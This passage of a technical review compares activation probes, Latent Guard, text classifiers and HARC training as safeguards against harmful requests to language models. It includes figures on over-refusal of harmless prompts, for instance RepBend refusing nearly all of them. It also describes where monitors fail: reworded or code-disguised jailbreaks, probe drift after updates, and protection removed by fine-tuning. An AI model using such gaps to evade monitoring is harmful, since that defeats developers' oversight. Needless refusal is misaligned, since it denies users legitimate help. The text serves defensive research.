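| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The second row shows that linear scores contained a signal in long prompts. The first probe failed because of how it combined the scores, so its failure isn't evidence that harmfulness stops being linearly readable in long inputs. The difficulty was detecting the signal without flagging too much harmless text.

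Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe performed nearly as well without that expense. Kramár and colleagues also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs. One of these designs had a weighted error of 2.53%, slightly below the selected probe's.

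The last column depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. When choosing cut-offs, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions. A probe can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but missed 42% of harmful requests that another Gemini model had reworded to avoid detection.

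Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and sends only prompts with scores in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. In both companies' systems, a harmful request with a very low probe score never reaches the second stage.

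Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. They also acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters they had found to build a monitor called Latent Guard. If a request's activation is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one, the system can, for example, cut off the model's response.

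On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get an answer from Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard's performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's across several kinds of jailbreak. Unlike a monitor that reads the refusal direction, Latent Guard can also identify harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, because their activations at the last instruction token tend to lie near the harmless cluster.

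Latent Guard did worse in Llorente-Saguer's comparison of safety classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.959, and it caught 57.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, whereas Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. The difference is probably because Llorente-Saguer used direct requests, which a text classifier can easily recognise, while persuasion prompts hide their harmful purpose in unusual wording. The 75% figure was also reported without a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how Latent Guard would perform with a cut-off strict enough for live traffic.

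The two comparisons together suggest that probes and text classifiers miss different requests, as Anthropic found with its own classifiers. Latent Guard would still miss requests, including some disguised prompts, that leave no harm signal at the last instruction token.

Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as robust to harmful fine-tuning because the harmfulness belief it relies on barely changed in their fine-tuned models. But a shift towards one cluster would still change its classifications. A stricter test would be to keep the original clusters, fine-tune the model and measure detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

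### Keeping a probe accurate after an update

A probe can lose its calibration whenever a company updates the underlying model, even for reasons unrelated to safety. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared the same probe on the same prompts before and after ordinary updates. The false-alarm rate at the old cut-off changed while the AUROC stayed about the same, so checking only for a drop in AUROC missed most of the failures.

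In a cascade, this kind of shift can raise costs or let harmful requests through. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, the second classifier receives about 30,000 requests per million instead of 10,000. If the scores fall, fewer harmful requests reach the second classifier, and the operator may notice only that running costs have dropped.

Compression can have the second effect. The same paper describes a study of pruning, which removed two of every four weights so that the model would need less computation to run. After pruning, the probe flagged fewer prompts at its old cut-off. The study also found that a high AUROC after compression didn't guarantee that the model would still refuse harmful requests.

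Developers can repair some probes without labelled examples. They run the same prompts through the old and new models, learn a mapping between the two sets of activations, and use it to realign the probe with the new model. *Operating-Point Failure* describes an earlier experiment in which this method repaired all 111 failed probes that needed it. But a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would be of little use on live traffic.

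*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) trains linear probes for four monitoring tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applies them unchanged after the model is fine-tuned or stored at lower numerical precision. Its benchmark is stricter than one that uses AUROC alone, because it also records the detection rate at false alarm rates of 1% and 5% and how well the probe's probabilities match the true rates.

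Resetting the cut-off is simpler than realigning activations, but it doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B after harmful fine-tuning, accuracy fell in four of the twelve combinations of layer and training run.

Training a model against a probe makes the probe harder to maintain. The fixed probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* stopped flagging harmful answers because of the shift described earlier. Probes that the researchers kept updating or replaced after each training step still detected harm, but they rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Under the simple rule from the fine-tuning section, a fixed probe would do no better than guessing after a 90-degree rotation.

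In one answer that was harmless on average, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that harmfulness was still detectable. The probe could also have been responding to an alarming word, so a test with matched harmless answers about bombs would be more convincing.

### Training recognition and refusal together

A monitor can act when a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. *HARC* tries to prevent this situation by training the model so that harm and refusal signals appear together. Chua and colleagues first measure both signals with cosine similarities. They compare the activation at the last instruction token with the harmfulness direction to get p, and the activation at the post-instruction token with the refusal direction to get q. The training loss is then

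harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

harmless prompt: max(0, p) + max(0, q)

Suppose a harmful prompt has p = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The harm signal is already strong enough, so the first term is 0. The second term is 0.4, and training can reduce it only by strengthening the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss pushes both signals down to zero or below.

The same kind of loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of an answer, because some disguised requests produce a harm signal only once the model starts answering. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones. The method acts on two to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart, and recalculates the directions every 200 training steps because training moves them.

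Neither formula makes one signal depend on the other, so a model could satisfy the loss by learning to raise each signal separately on the harmful training prompts. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect and comes from repeated training and recalculation. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers, and persona and rewritten prompts moved closer to plain harmful ones.

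They compared HARC with several other methods, including *circuit breakers*. This 2024 method makes the activations for harmful content perpendicular to what they were in the original model, and leaves those for harmless content mostly unchanged. It is meant to disrupt the processing that produces a harmful answer, so it doesn't depend on the model refusing.

The harm score in the table is GPT-4o's average rating of the models' replies to four kinds of jailbreak, rescaled so that 0 is a full refusal and 1 is full compliance. A score of 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of attacks succeeded. The refusal columns show the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

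| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B: harm score | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC reduced harmful compliance without making the models refuse more of these harmless prompts, and the models' average scores on general ability tests barely changed. Another method, RepBend, led to even lower harm scores in both models, but it made Llama refuse 88% of the harmless prompts and Qwen refuse all of them. The circuit-breaker result for Qwen may understate how well that method works, since Chua and colleagues had to change its settings to get even a partial effect.

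HARC also lowered the harm score in larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 6.5% in Llama and from 0.4% to 3.5% in Qwen.

### How much the coupling adds

HARC includes ordinary refusal training, so some of its benefit does not come from the directions. Chua and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the loss. The table shows average harm scores over three of the jailbreaks.

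| Loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusals, with original predictions on harmless prompts preserved | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt and the answer | 0.120 | 0.173 |

The version without coupling achieved 70% of the full method's improvement in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so coupling accounts for the other 30% and 50%. But adding coupling to the answer as well as the prompt didn't lower the harm score further in either model. The main benefit of this addition was that Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts (2.6% instead of 5.7%). So these results give little support to the idea that the answer's harm signal helps stop jailbreaks that the prompt's signal misses.

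Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop. HARC lowered the harm score for these requests only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, and their activations stayed among those of harmless prompts. This may be because the training data contained few prompts in this disguise, and because a model trained to respond to a harm signal can't do so when the signal is absent. Chua and colleagues argue that the loss barely affects an activation with no component along the harmfulness direction. That explanation is less likely, because the cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular, so the loss should push hardest on those activations.

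### Protection that fine-tuning removes

HARC protects against jailbreak prompts but not against people who can retrain the model. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples, it lost its protection after about 160 of them. Ordinary refusal training lasted about as long, while circuit breakers provided partial protection up to about 400 examples.

Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which is also why it preserves the model's other abilities. Circuit breakers change the activations more broadly at two layers, so an attacker has more to reverse. This explanation is plausible, but the test covers one model and doesn't control for other differences between the methods. Even circuit breakers failed after a few hundred examples, which is a small amount of data for someone who has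 the weights.

HARC and circuit breakers also change the activations that a monitor reads. A developer who uses either one with a probe should fit the probe after that training, because a probe fitted beforehand may have the wrong direction or cut-off.

### What each change breaks

An external text classifier has its own weights, so a change in the guarded model's activations can't rotate the classifier's directions or shift its scores. It still has weaknesses, as Llama Guard 3 did with the persuasion prompts. In a cascade, the classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so a broken probe can keep harmful text from reaching it.

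Running a fixed set of labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the whole system after every update is a better check than also sending a random 1% of traffic to the classifier. The random sample would find few missed attacks, because if 100 in a million requests were harmful, it would contain one of them on average.

External classifiers and probes protect only models that a company runs on its own computers. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers or probes, leaving only the model's own training as protection.

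The table lists five changes to the geometry and the safeguards each would disable. Researchers have observed the first two and the fourth in harmfulness or refusal experiments. They have found reversal in tests of factuality and ethics, but not yet in tests of harmfulness. They have no clear evidence that separability is lost after harmful fine-tuning.

| Change | Safeguard that fails | Whether refitting or recalibration repairs it | Protection that remains |
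|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: harm stays separable, but along another direction | Probes fitted before the change, and training penalties tied to the old direction | Refitting works, as it did in Gemma 3; a new cut-off alone does not | Text classifiers that receive traffic independently of the probe, and the model's own refusals |
| Threshold shift: all scores move together | The probe's old cut-off, which now misses harm or sends too much to the second stage | A new cut-off works if the ranking is intact; after harmful fine-tuning it has helped only partly | Independent text classifiers, and refusals if the update left them intact |
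| Reversal in context: harmless requests outscore harmful ones in some conversations | Any probe with a fixed direction, but only in those conversations | A new cut-off can't help; refitting on similar conversations might, but remains untested for harmfulness | Text classifiers, unless the conversation misleads them too |
| Recognition detached from refusal: the model registers harm but answers anyway | The model's refusals, including those strengthened by HARC | Neither restores refusal, which requires retraining; a harm probe may still need a new cut-off | Harm probes such as Latent Guard, and text classifiers |
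| Lost separability: no flat boundary works | All linear probes, and training that relies on a linear harm signal | Neither works; a nonlinear probe could help if the activations still contain the information | Independent text classifiers, and any refusals that don't depend on the lost signal |
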